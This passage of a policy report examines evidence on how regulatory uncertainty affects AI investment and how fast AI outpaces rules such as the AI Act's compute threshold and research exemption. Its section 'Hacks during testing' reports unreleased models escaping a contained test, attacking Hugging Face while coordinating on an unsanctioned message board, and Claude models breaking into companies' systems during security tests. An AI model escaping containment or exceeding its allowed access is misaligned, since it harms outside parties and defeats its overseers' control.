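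TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a February 2026 survey, apparently by the same group, that put the average yearly loss from legal uncertainty at €94,000 to €322,000 per firm. Firms cannot observe what they would have sold under clearer law, so these figures are at best informed guesses.

Official bodies have less reason to exaggerate the burden of regulation in their surveys, though they may have other biases. In April 2026 the DRCF, a forum of British digital regulators, published *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*, which combines a survey of firms with interviews. About 29% of firms named technical skills as a main hurdle to building or adapting AI systems. People responsible for compliance wanted worked examples and templates more than new rules. Legal uncertainty did affect some decisions. For example, start-ups were unsure when an AI tool crosses the line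 into regulated legal advice, which could determine whether they pursued a product. But the article concludes that "much of the real delay is organisational". The forum's regulators already prefer applying existing rules to adding new ones, so the reported preference for guidance over new rules suits them.

Managers who blame the law for a delay avoid admitting that their company lacks skilled staff, and they may not know which obstacle mattered most. Changes in plans also don't always lead to action. In an experiment with German tax advisers, *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) found that information about automation increased plans to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points but had no effect on the number of job vacancies firms posted. The experiment did not track AI purchases, so the advisers may have carried out those plans. None of these surveys checked what firms bought, so they cannot establish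 how much investment is delayed by regulation.

### Products withheld from Europe

A company that withholds a finished product from Europe gives up sales, so its complaint about regulation is more credible than a survey answer. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) mentions two cases from the summer of 2024. Meta decided not to offer the EU its future multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. Apple held back its new AI features there, citing regulatory concerns.

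Neither case is simple evidence about the AI Act. Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones, while the law was still in force. Apple may have received clearer answers from regulators, finished extra engineering work, or decided it had nothing more to gain by waiting.

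A company that calls a law unclear may not know whether regulators will accept its product. But a company that knows exactly what the law requires also has good reason to call it unclear if it hopes that disappointed customers will press politicians to relax it. Later events can help distinguish the two cases. If the company launches as soon as a regulator publishes guidance, without any change in the requirements, uncertainty was probably the obstacle. If it launches only after winning an exemption, it was probably bargaining. If rivals sell similar products under the same law throughout, the uncertainty cannot have stopped every company from launching.

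Withholding a product to bargain with regulators is most plausible for very large companies, because their absence from a market makes the news. A ten-person developer that skips Europe puts no pressure on regulators, so its reason is more likely to be cost or doubt about the law. Small developers' decisions might therefore reveal more about legal uncertainty than the well-known cases do, but nobody records the products that small firms never launch.

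### How managers and shareholders react

An experiment can at least ensure that the people who read about a law resemble those who do not. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, recruited 1,245 American managers online, all from businesses with at least 50 employees. The control group read a short text that mentioned bias, safety and privacy but no law. Each of the other managers read about one of four kinds of regulation:

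- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a general AI bill then before Congress
- the approach of the federal agency that oversees the manager's industry
- California's new data privacy law
- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights

The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, from zero to ten or more. The average was 3.4. Reading about the general AI bill reduced the number by 0.55, or about 16%. A reminder of existing law reduced it by at least as much, but the texts about particular agencies had no significant effect.

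Lee and colleagues think managers were unsure how existing law applies to AI. Their later Brookings article, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, suggests that clearer rules for each sector could encourage adoption. But a reminder that a company can lose a discrimination lawsuit might deter managers even if they understood the law perfectly. The agencies described in the texts also differed in strictness. Health care managers read about an agency that wanted to approve AI products before sale, while transport managers read about one that was removing barriers and issuing voluntary guidance. Information about regulation did not reduce planned adoption in transport, so the weaker average effect of the agency texts may partly reflect lenient rules.

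These managers became more cautious when they remembered existing laws that already applied to them. This suggests that the absence of AI statutes may not be enough for adoption to flourish.

All four texts also made managers consider safety more important. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the experiment, describes a trade-off between this awareness of risks and the intention to adopt AI. Managers who read about the general bill moved about three percentage points of their planned AI budget into strategy, mostly from staff training and purchased software. None of the texts significantly changed the total budget. Regulation may thus have led managers to plan fewer but more careful uses of AI, although the survey took about seven minutes and nobody had to act on their answers.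 It also took place in 2019, before the public had chatbots that could write a usable report, and a firm might now find it harder to do without AI.

*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) examines American companies' share prices after President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. Shen ranked the companies by how much executives and analysts discussed AI on conference calls. Over the ten days after the order, shares in the companies that discussed AI most did 1.84% worse than shares in those that discussed it least, after adjusting for movements in the whole market. The gap shrank when Shen left out the largest firms.

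Shen interprets this as an effect of regulatory uncertainty. But Shen's model treats the order as a shift towards unfavourable policy, which would reduce share prices even if investors knew exactly what would follow. The order might have made policy more predictable by revealing what the administration wanted. Other news in those ten days could also have contributed, and a fall in a company's share price does not show that it invested less.

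### American investors after Europe's data protection law

The GDPR is the best-studied European case because it took effect across the EU on a single day in May 2018 and researchers have detailed records of venture capital deals. It also matters to AI companies because many train or run their products on personal data.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) estimates the GDPR's effect with a triple-difference design, which compares financing rounds before and after the law took effect, in data-heavy and other industries, and in Europe and the United States. Suppose that after the law took effect, rounds in Europe fell by 12% in data-heavy industries and by 2% in others. A weak European economy could not easily explain that 10-point gap, because it would have hurt both groups. Suppose also that rounds in the United States,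 where the GDPR had less influence, rose by 6% in data-heavy industries and by 1% in others. Data-heavy industries there gained 5 points relative to the rest, so the estimated effect in Europe is a fall of 15 points. Using real data for 2014 to 2019, the paper reports a relative decline of 19.2% in rounds that included American investors but no EU investors.

European start-ups did not necessarily lose 19.2% of their funding, because an American investor who began working with a European partner would also leave this category. There is evidence that many did. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that joint deals between American and EU investors became considerably more common, usually with the American as the junior partner. It also estimated that the number of EU deals led by American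 investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested by 13%. The falls for EU investors were smaller and not statistically significant.

NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and says that the pullback eased over time. It was sharpest for data-related companies and for those raising money for the first time. (The Data Catalyst Institute supported two of the researchers on that version.)

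Uncertainty is a plausible cause. Jia and colleagues explain that compliance with GDPR depended on broad principles that courts had not fully tested, so a start-up could not be sure whether its product was lawful or how much it would cost to change. Compliance was also expensive, and Jia names both factors in INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* found much smaller effects between April 2016, when the GDPR's final text became public, and May 2018, when it took effect, than afterward. If investors had been waiting mainly to learn how officials would apply the regulation, investment should have fallen noticeably during those two years. The timing therefore suggests that the duties themselves mattered more than the anticipation of them.

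However, some uncertainty may have peaked when the law took effect. Many small companies rely on the compliance arrangements of large platforms, and Jia and colleagues note that many platforms announced theirs only around the start date, and some changed them later. An article in Competition Policy International reports that the effects were larger in the first six months and that some persisted into 2019. The effects could have weakened because investors learned what regulators would accept, or because companies finished paying the one-time cost of redesigning their systems.

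Either way, two years' notice and a firm start date did not prevent the fall. That is a reason for AI regulators not only to keep to the start date but also to publish practical guidance well before duties begin.

### Patents and medical devices after the AI Act

Tomić and Dragičević mostly found no similar harm in patent data. They examined 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and compared the EU with other places before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. Patenting in the relevant technologies did not fall in absolute terms after any of these policies. EU applicants filed 98% more applications for core AI technologies in 2021 than their average for 2016 to 2020, while American applicants filed 79% more.

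The AI Act comparison starts with the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and covers only that year. Many patent applications filed in 2021 must have come from research that began before the proposal, and companies had no duties under the Act until 2025. A longer comparison would have to account for ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 set off a boom centred on American companies. In a stricter test, Tomić and Dragičević compared the EU with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path before 2021. The EU did slightly better than the mix, but chance could easily have produced the difference.

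The GDPR result is compatible with the decline in American venture capital. Tomić and Dragičević counted patents in computer security and encryption, which a privacy law might well encourage. Their count would miss a start-up that abandoned a product because it depended on personal data. EU applications in this field grew by 23%, compared with 47% for American applications. But the EU led by 71% to 44% for patents with international applicants or inventors, which are a rough sign of quality.

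Tomić and Dragičević's comparison of policy signals with regulation is more directly relevant to certainty. They measured how strongly the EU had signalled its intentions by keeping a running total of its policy documents on each technology from 2005 to 2023, including 17 on AI. They then tested whether patenting was more closely related to this total or to a simple before-and-after indicator for the law. For AI and privacy, patenting was much more closely related to the running total, while for green technology the announcement of the Green Deal mattered more. They conclude that AI firms responded to the commitment the EU had built up over years rather than to the introduction of regulation.

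The estimate is weak evidence that a consistent policy direction encourages innovation before any duty applies. A running total of policy documents can only rise, and AI patenting was rising quickly during the same years for reasons unrelated to EU policy. Officials also write more about a technology when it is booming. Taken literally, the estimate implies that each extra policy document raised AI patenting by about 60%, which is hard to believe. The before-and-after indicator doesn't measure enforcement, because nobody was enforcing the AI Act during the period. The Act also coincided with large subsidies for research and computer chips, and Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they cannot separate its effects from those of the subsidies.

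*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compared approvals, patent filings and venture funding for health care AI products before and after the Act's announcement, using six years of data. It found no sustained, statistically significant change in any source except OECD data, where averages differed between EU and other countries. Makers of medical AI already had to meet strict device rules, so the proposed Act may have changed their plans less than those of companies selling, for example, hiring software. A small effect could also be hard to detect in a field with few approvals.

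These two studies make it unlikely that the announcement of the AI Act caused a collapse in European AI research. In an earlier survey by the German AI association KI Verband, 73% of venture capitalists expected the Act to make Europe's AI start-ups less competitive. Patents and device approvals don't show whether they were right, because a start-up can keep inventing and still lose customers to an American rival. Most of the Act's heaviest duties have not yet taken effect.

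### Why Europe and the United States differ

Europe's investment gap with the United States predates its AI legislation. NBER reports that over the past decade venture capital investment averaged 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Tomić and Dragičević calculate that the American lead in total research spending also grew, from 0.82% of GDP in 2005 to 1.40% in 2023. It did not grow faster when the EU adopted any of the three policies.

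They also estimated how much of this research gap several factors explain, using data from 33 countries.

| Factor | Share of the EU–US research gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Mix of industries | 48% |
| Public spending on research | 34% |
| Supply of venture capital | 12% |
| Market integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% |

The last figure is based on an OECD index of general product market regulation, so it does not measure the effect of EU technology law specifically. The data also end in 2023, before the AI Act became law. The shares add up to about 155% because the factors overlap, so they cannot be read as parts of a fixed total. Regulation could also influence the mix of industries, for instance by discouraging software companies, and the method would then attribute that harm to the industry mix. The estimate is reasonable evidence that general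 market regulation is not the main cause of Europe's research gap, but it provides little information about the effect of AI rules and none about the effect of uncertainty over future rules.

Figures for AI investment can mislead because a few very large deals dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that such deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. Computing infrastructure appeared to take 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but most of that came from a single entry in the data. Within the EU alone, the share was 28%, and investment there had not recovered above its 2021 level. Interest rates rose sharply after 2021, and one postponed data-centre deal could noticeably change a country's total for the year, so the weak recovery is hard to attribute to the AI Act.

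Comparisons of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the survey question. A firm where one employee sometimes uses a chatbot may count as an adopter in one survey and not in another. Even a well-measured gap between European and American firms could have several causes. Jones reports that the OECD considers European companies both too small and too constrained by regulation to benefit fully from new technologies. Smaller firms are less likely to have staff who can adapt an AI system, and a country with many software companies will probably adopt AI sooner than one with many small manufacturers.

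British firms face no general AI statute at home, but some still told the DRCF's researchers that they were unsure about their duties and liability, and some founders feared that prolonged uncertainty over copyright would push AI development abroad. A European company with the same complaints might blame the AI Act, even though repealing it would not resolve them.

Patent records provide some evidence on whether American firms are capturing European talent. In 2022, European companies and institutions filed the equivalent of about 98 AI patents invented in the United States, while American ones filed about 77 invented in the EU. Tomić and Dragičević interpret this as a net flow of talent to Europe. But these patents can come from people who have not moved, such as an American engineer in a German company's California laboratory, and the figures leave out founders who move to the United States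 before they patent anything. Europe's lead on this measure also shrank by more than half between 2018 and 2022.

### Uncertainty about AI itself

Even if the law were settled, firms would not know which AI tools will be worth having in two years. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, Reyes (2026) built a monthly index of such uncertainty from newspapers in the United States, Britain and the euro area. An article counts if it contains at least one term for AI, one for the economy and one for uncertainty, such as "risk" or "unpredictable". Unlike Baker and colleagues' index of economic policy uncertainty, Reyes's index does not require a term for government policy.

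The index therefore rises for many reasons besides regulation. It jumped after President Biden's executive order of October 2023, but also after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023 and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. ESCoE's *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy* describes AI uncertainty as uncertainty about how fast the technology will advance, which jobs it will affect and how people will adapt, and contrasts this with uncertainty about government policy.

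News about AI often raises both hopes and uncertainty. To isolate the uncertainty, Reyes adapted the event-based method that Gavriilidis and colleagues used for climate policy. An unexpected rise in this uncertainty reduced American hourly pay by about 0.1% and hours worked by nearly 0.2%. Share prices fell by about 0.3%, but employment and industrial output barely changed.

*Uncertainty the hidden macroeconomic cost of AI*, a later summary by Reyes, concludes that the effect is "not mainly about firms postponing costly hiring or investment". Workers who fear being replaced by a machine may accept lower pay, and employers can shorten hours before deciding whether to dismiss anyone. This process differs from the waiting that Dixit and Pindyck describe. Citing the index as proof that unclear AI laws delay investment would misstate both the cause and the effect.

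Reyes also argues that technological uncertainty does not resolve itself the way uncertainty about an election or a court ruling does, because each advance can raise new questions. A government cannot remove this uncertainty by settling its rules. Some of the executives who told Dentons that regulation was delaying them may have been just as unsure whether a tool they bought would soon be obsolete, but the headline question was only about regulation.

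### Separating uncertainty from regulation

Of these studies, only Reyes isolates uncertainty, and the uncertainty is about AI in general. The managers' experiment, the GDPR studies and the research on the AI Act measure responses to regulation as a whole, including its cost, its strictness and any doubt about its meaning. Shen sets out to measure regulatory uncertainty, but the fall in share prices could also reflect an expectation of stricter rules. Dolls and colleagues varied the expected carbon price and the uncertainty around it separately in their work with German manufacturers, but no AI study has yet done the same for AI regulation.

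The same method would work for AI. Researchers could tell some employers that complying with a hiring law will cost €100,000, and tell others that it is equally likely to cost €50,000 or €150,000 and that they will learn which in a year. The average cost is the same, so any difference between the groups would come from the uncertainty. A third group, given the same odds but no date for learning the cost, would help show whether employers are waiting for information or simply dislike risk. The researchers could then check which employers had bought hiring software, rather than rely on stated plans.

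If purchases of hiring tools rise after Colorado publishes its final rules, the cause could be the rules' clarity, their leniency, or both. To separate the two, researchers could ask employers beforehand how strict they expect the rules to be, then focus on those who guessed about right. For these employers, the final rules would change little except how sure they were of what the rules require.

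The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties is even harder to interpret. European AI investment could rise over the next year because of the lighter burden, even if firms now trust the timetable less. Researchers could better judge whether that trust has fallen by looking at spending on compliance.

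## How quickly AI developments have outrun written rules

Lawmakers need a good reason to keep changing the rules, even without a precise estimate of what uncertainty costs firms. The usual reason given is that AI develops too quickly for a fixed rule to stay useful. The EU's AI Act is a good test of this claim because its main provisions and the developments that strained them have known dates.

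### A draft that predated ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026), the Commission assumed in its draft that each AI system had a specific purpose, such as health care, education or policing, and set stricter duties for riskier purposes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The model behind it could suggest a diagnosis, write a story or produce software, so it belonged in several of the draft's risk categories at once.

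The European Parliament responded with a separate chapter on general-purpose models, whose duties apply whatever the model's purpose. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains that these duties began in 2025, but that the Commission could not investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026. The EU took 44 months from ChatGPT's release to have enforceable rules for such models. AI improved considerably in the meantime. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of ability. GPT-4, released less than four months after ChatGPT, scored 126, and the best model available when enforcement began scored 162.

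Schrepel thinks the EU could adapt only because the AI Act had not yet passed. That may be too strong, since the EU has already amended the Act once. But an amendment would have meant starting the legislative process again.

The kind of model that did not fit the draft's categories already existed when officials wrote them. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples in 2020, the year before the Commission's proposal. By 2023, such models worked much better and had far more users. Officials with better technical advice might have noticed the problem in 2021, so the mismatch came partly from a lack of foresight and not only from the speed of AI development.

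### What a compute threshold measures

The AI Act's new chapter identifies the most capable models by a training compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each word fragment of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments would need about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than three times the threshold. California's law on frontier developers uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, as did President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

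Both numbers measure training computation, which serves as a proxy for ability, which in turn serves as a proxy for risk, and no particular harm begins at either number. The link between computation and ability is real, because models trained with more computation have tended to do better on tests. The measure is also convenient because a developer can calculate it before training starts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also notes that only a few companies make the necessary chips, which makes large training runs easier to detect.

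But the link to ability is weakening. The table compares Epoch AI's index with the training figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Two of those training figures are estimates.

| Model | Release | Training operations | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> (estimate) | Yes | 126 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | 129 |
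| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | 133 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (estimate) | Yes | 150 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored seven points higher than GPT-4 with about a sixth of the computation, though the margins of error on the two scores overlap slightly. The Act's presumption covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 with only about three times the computation. That computation was below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so GPT-5 alone would not bring OpenAI under California's law or the proposed FRONTIER Act.

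One cause is that researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also discusses distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can have similar abilities yet fall below the compute threshold. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular task, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, so it can add a new ability while barely changing the total.

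Developers can also improve results by using more computation each time the model answers. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, fifty independent attempts give it a 92% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are most useful where a computer can easily check each one, as with software that either runs or fails. Models can also reason for longer before they answer. DeepSeek trained V3 further to do this, and released the result as R1 less than a month after V3. R1 scored almost seven points higher, although the extra training was small compared with V3's original training.

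Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the threshold rules in Europe, Britain and the United States counts computation at the time of use. That omission is becoming more serious. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of computation in training and in use. This would be more accurate, but a developer does not know in advance how much computation its customers will use, so it might not know whether the law covered its model until after the release.

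A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. Many of these models will presumably be ordinary products by then. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had 38 people on its safety team in July 2026.

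Ansari still considers thresholds useful as a first filter. The first company to reach a new level of ability usually spends heavily on training, so it will probably exceed a threshold. If the ability is dangerous, companies that reach it later also matter, but thresholds work less well for those that do so cheaply, as DeepSeek did 21 months after GPT-4.

The European Commission applies its threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, more flexibly. Its *General FAQ* calls the threshold "not an absolute rule", so a model below it can still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks. A flexible threshold lasts longer, but it makes developers near it less sure of their duties.

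### Hacks during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a supposedly contained test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests.

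The AI Act already had rules for this kind of danger. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. It is legally unclear when in a model's life that duty begins. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover tests of unreleased models, even if a test harms outsiders.

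The Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

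*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives a reason for the Commission's view. Developers often use models in their own work before releasing them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months. Pistillo argues that such a model is already in service, so the exemption for earlier testing no longer applies. A separate exemption covers models built solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads it narrowly. On this view, whether the Act covers the July hack could depend on what else OpenAI was doing with the models at the time. Pistillo still calls the issue an open question.

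The Commission has been cautious so far. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it by 31 July, according to Foo (2026), and by early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. If it finds a breach, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

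Lawmakers could have avoided much of this doubt. California's law, passed the year after the AI Act, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The EU tied its duties to the moment a product reaches the market, which is when most products begin to affect outsiders, but AI agents with access to computer networks can affect outsiders much earlier.

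### The current pace

Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of how much AI changes between one review of a law and the next. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Models without this training improved by six points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as above the earlier trend. An earlier version had scored 162 in June, so the best score rose by about 12 points in five months, when the trend implied six.

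The AI Act requires a review of the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The best score rose by 48 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2, a period slightly shorter than four years. The Act also requires a yearly check of its bans and its list of high-risk uses. Much less changes between yearly checks, but even one year now brings a large change.

The pace of AI development may still be increasing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) gives the impression that everything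 at Anthropic is moving twice as fast, but METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and many valuable tasks are not well specified. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so lawmakers cannot check the estimate themselves.

A legislature that sets review dates according to the past pace of AI may therefore set them too far apart. But neither measure tracks harm. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI also polled American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls were only three months apart and would miss attacks on companies, but they give some reason not to assume that risk rises in step with test scores.

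### Harms and duties that change slowly

Many of the harms that people fear from AI are old. The age-discrimination claim over Workday's screening software rests on a statute from 1967. A scam caller who uses software to imitate a relative's voice is still committing fraud. A patient who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice suffers the same injury as one who takes it because of an error in a leaflet.

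AI can still make these harms more common, because software that imitates a voice costs a criminal very little. That may call for more investigators, but it does not make the definition of fraud obsolete. AI can also leave doubt about who is responsible, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, where nobody questioned that age discrimination was illegal. Researchers do not seem to have measured how quickly such harms change, so the case for treating them as stable relies mostly on how long the laws against them have lasted.

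Some of the AI Act's own provisions have a similar advantage. Its ban on inferring employees' emotions applies to a use, so it covers any new model an employer uses that way. The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, which the Commission's guidelines define by the events a malfunction leads to, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The Act's list of these events includes deaths, serious damage to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer would have to report such an event even if it came from a technique invented after the Act passed.

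Reporting duties of this kind usually apply only after someone has suffered harm, so an escape that does no damage may go unreported. And if the research exemption removes a test from the Act's scope, the developer has no duty under the Act to report what happened, however clearly the Act defines an incident.

A broad standard can also adapt without an amendment. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is "obvious". Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher at the think tank Interface, told Soares that nobody can reliably predict how future AI interactions will feel. AI images have already become harder to recognise. Epoch AI found that people could identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but only 54% for models released since 2025, which is close to guessing. If conversations with AI become similarly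 hard to recognise, fewer will be obvious and companies will have to tell people more often. That protects the public, but a company may not notice when its product no longer qualifies for the exception.

### Which rules age fastest

The time before each rule ran into trouble differed greatly according to what the rule depended on.

| What the rule depends on | Example | Development that tested it | Time between them |
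|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training computation | AI Act's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 6 months |
| A system's intended purpose | AI Act's first draft, April 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 19 months |
| Whether a model is in use or on the market | AI Act's research exemption, June 2024 | Hacking of Hugging Face, July 2026 | 25 months |
| The harm done | US age-discrimination law, 1967 | Claim over screening software, 2025 | 57 years, and the law still applied |

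These are well-known cases rather than a random sample. Unsuccessful laws from 1967 are easy to forget, and it is too early to say that the AI Act's incident-reporting duty has lasted. But a plausible reason for the pattern is that the first three rules relied on facts about how companies built, sold or released AI at the time, while the fourth relied on an injury that people suffered long before computers.

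A rule that ages quickly can still be easy to repair. Officials can replace a number without changing the rest of the law, whereas fixing the AI Act's purpose-based categories required a new chapter. Rules that depend on a stage of development may be the easiest to get right from the start, as California's treatment of internal use suggests.

The rules that age fastest also tend to give firms the most certainty at first. A developer can calculate whether its next model will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but not whether it will cause a serious incident. Lawmakers therefore cannot replace thresholds with duties based on harm without losing some of that certainty. They have a good case for frequently revising the provisions that decide which models are covered and when, but a much weaker one for frequently changing the rules on hiring tools, where the wrong that the law aims to prevent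 has hardly changed.

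## How AI rules have been revised so far, and in which direction

Lawmakers have so far mostly revised the rules that go out of date slowly. The EU and Colorado both rewrote their duties on uses such as hiring, but the EU did not change its compute threshold or its research exemption. New evidence of risk is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the revisions. Businesses and politicians may have pressed for looser rules, or the original rules may have been unworkable.

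### The postponement in Europe

On 19 November 2025, before most of the AI Act applied, the European Commission proposed amending it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The bill covered many loosely related details, but its most important change was to the timing of the high-risk duties. These were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. The Commission warned that standards, guidance and national authorities would not be ready, which would make compliance more expensive.

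It therefore proposed that the duties begin six months after the Commission decided that enough standards or other aids were available for listed uses, and twelve months after that decision for products. Without such a decision, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. A vendor of hiring software would have known the latest possible start date and had six months' warning of any earlier one.

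Caroli (2025), who worked on the Parliament's side in the original negotiations, pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that companies would gain from keeping the standards unfinished until the final dates. Caroli also doubted that standards were the main obstacle. They are voluntary, and a company can prove compliance in other ways, but the law cannot work without national enforcers. On that view, the governments that had not named their authorities were more to blame than the standards bodies.

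The Council and the Parliament both rejected the trigger in March 2026, keeping the two final dates and removing the possibility of an earlier start. The Parliament committees in charge of the bill said they wanted "legal certainty and predictability". They approved their version by 101 votes to 9, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament then approved it by 569 to 45, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

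Business groups disagreed about when the Act's duties should begin. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that CCIA's European branch asked for the fixed dates that lawmakers chose, while SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the start to depend on standards and guidance. Telecoms companies wanted the duties to begin a full year after the standards were in place. The sporting goods federation FESI had also asked for fixed dates, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* page. A date that arrives before the standards is a greater risk for small companies, which may not be able to start without them, than for large ones, which can pay lawyers to interpret the Act.

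Fixed dates can delay protection. The trigger could only have brought the duties forward, so lawmakers gained certainty by choosing the latest start in every case. If the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that the standards were ready, the Act would have protected job applicants from July, five months earlier than it will now.

A fixed date also doesn't ensure that the standards will be ready. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time". But it gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor their systems after sale. Vendors of hiring tools could have only three months to apply that guidance, half the notice the trigger would have given them.

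The amendment itself was nearly late. Caroli had urged the Commission to put the postponement in a separate bill, which could have passed within a couple of months, and warned that combining it with contentious changes risked letting the old duties take effect for a few months before lawmakers agreed. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a deal expected in late April slipped because of a dispute over regulated products. The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law was published on 24 July and took effect three days later. This was only six days before the original deadline, although few firms can still have expected that deadline to hold.

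### What Europe loosened and tightened

Some of the changes permanently reduced duties. An AI system now counts as performing a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes, for example, software meant solely for convenience or efficiency. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery that contains AI, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

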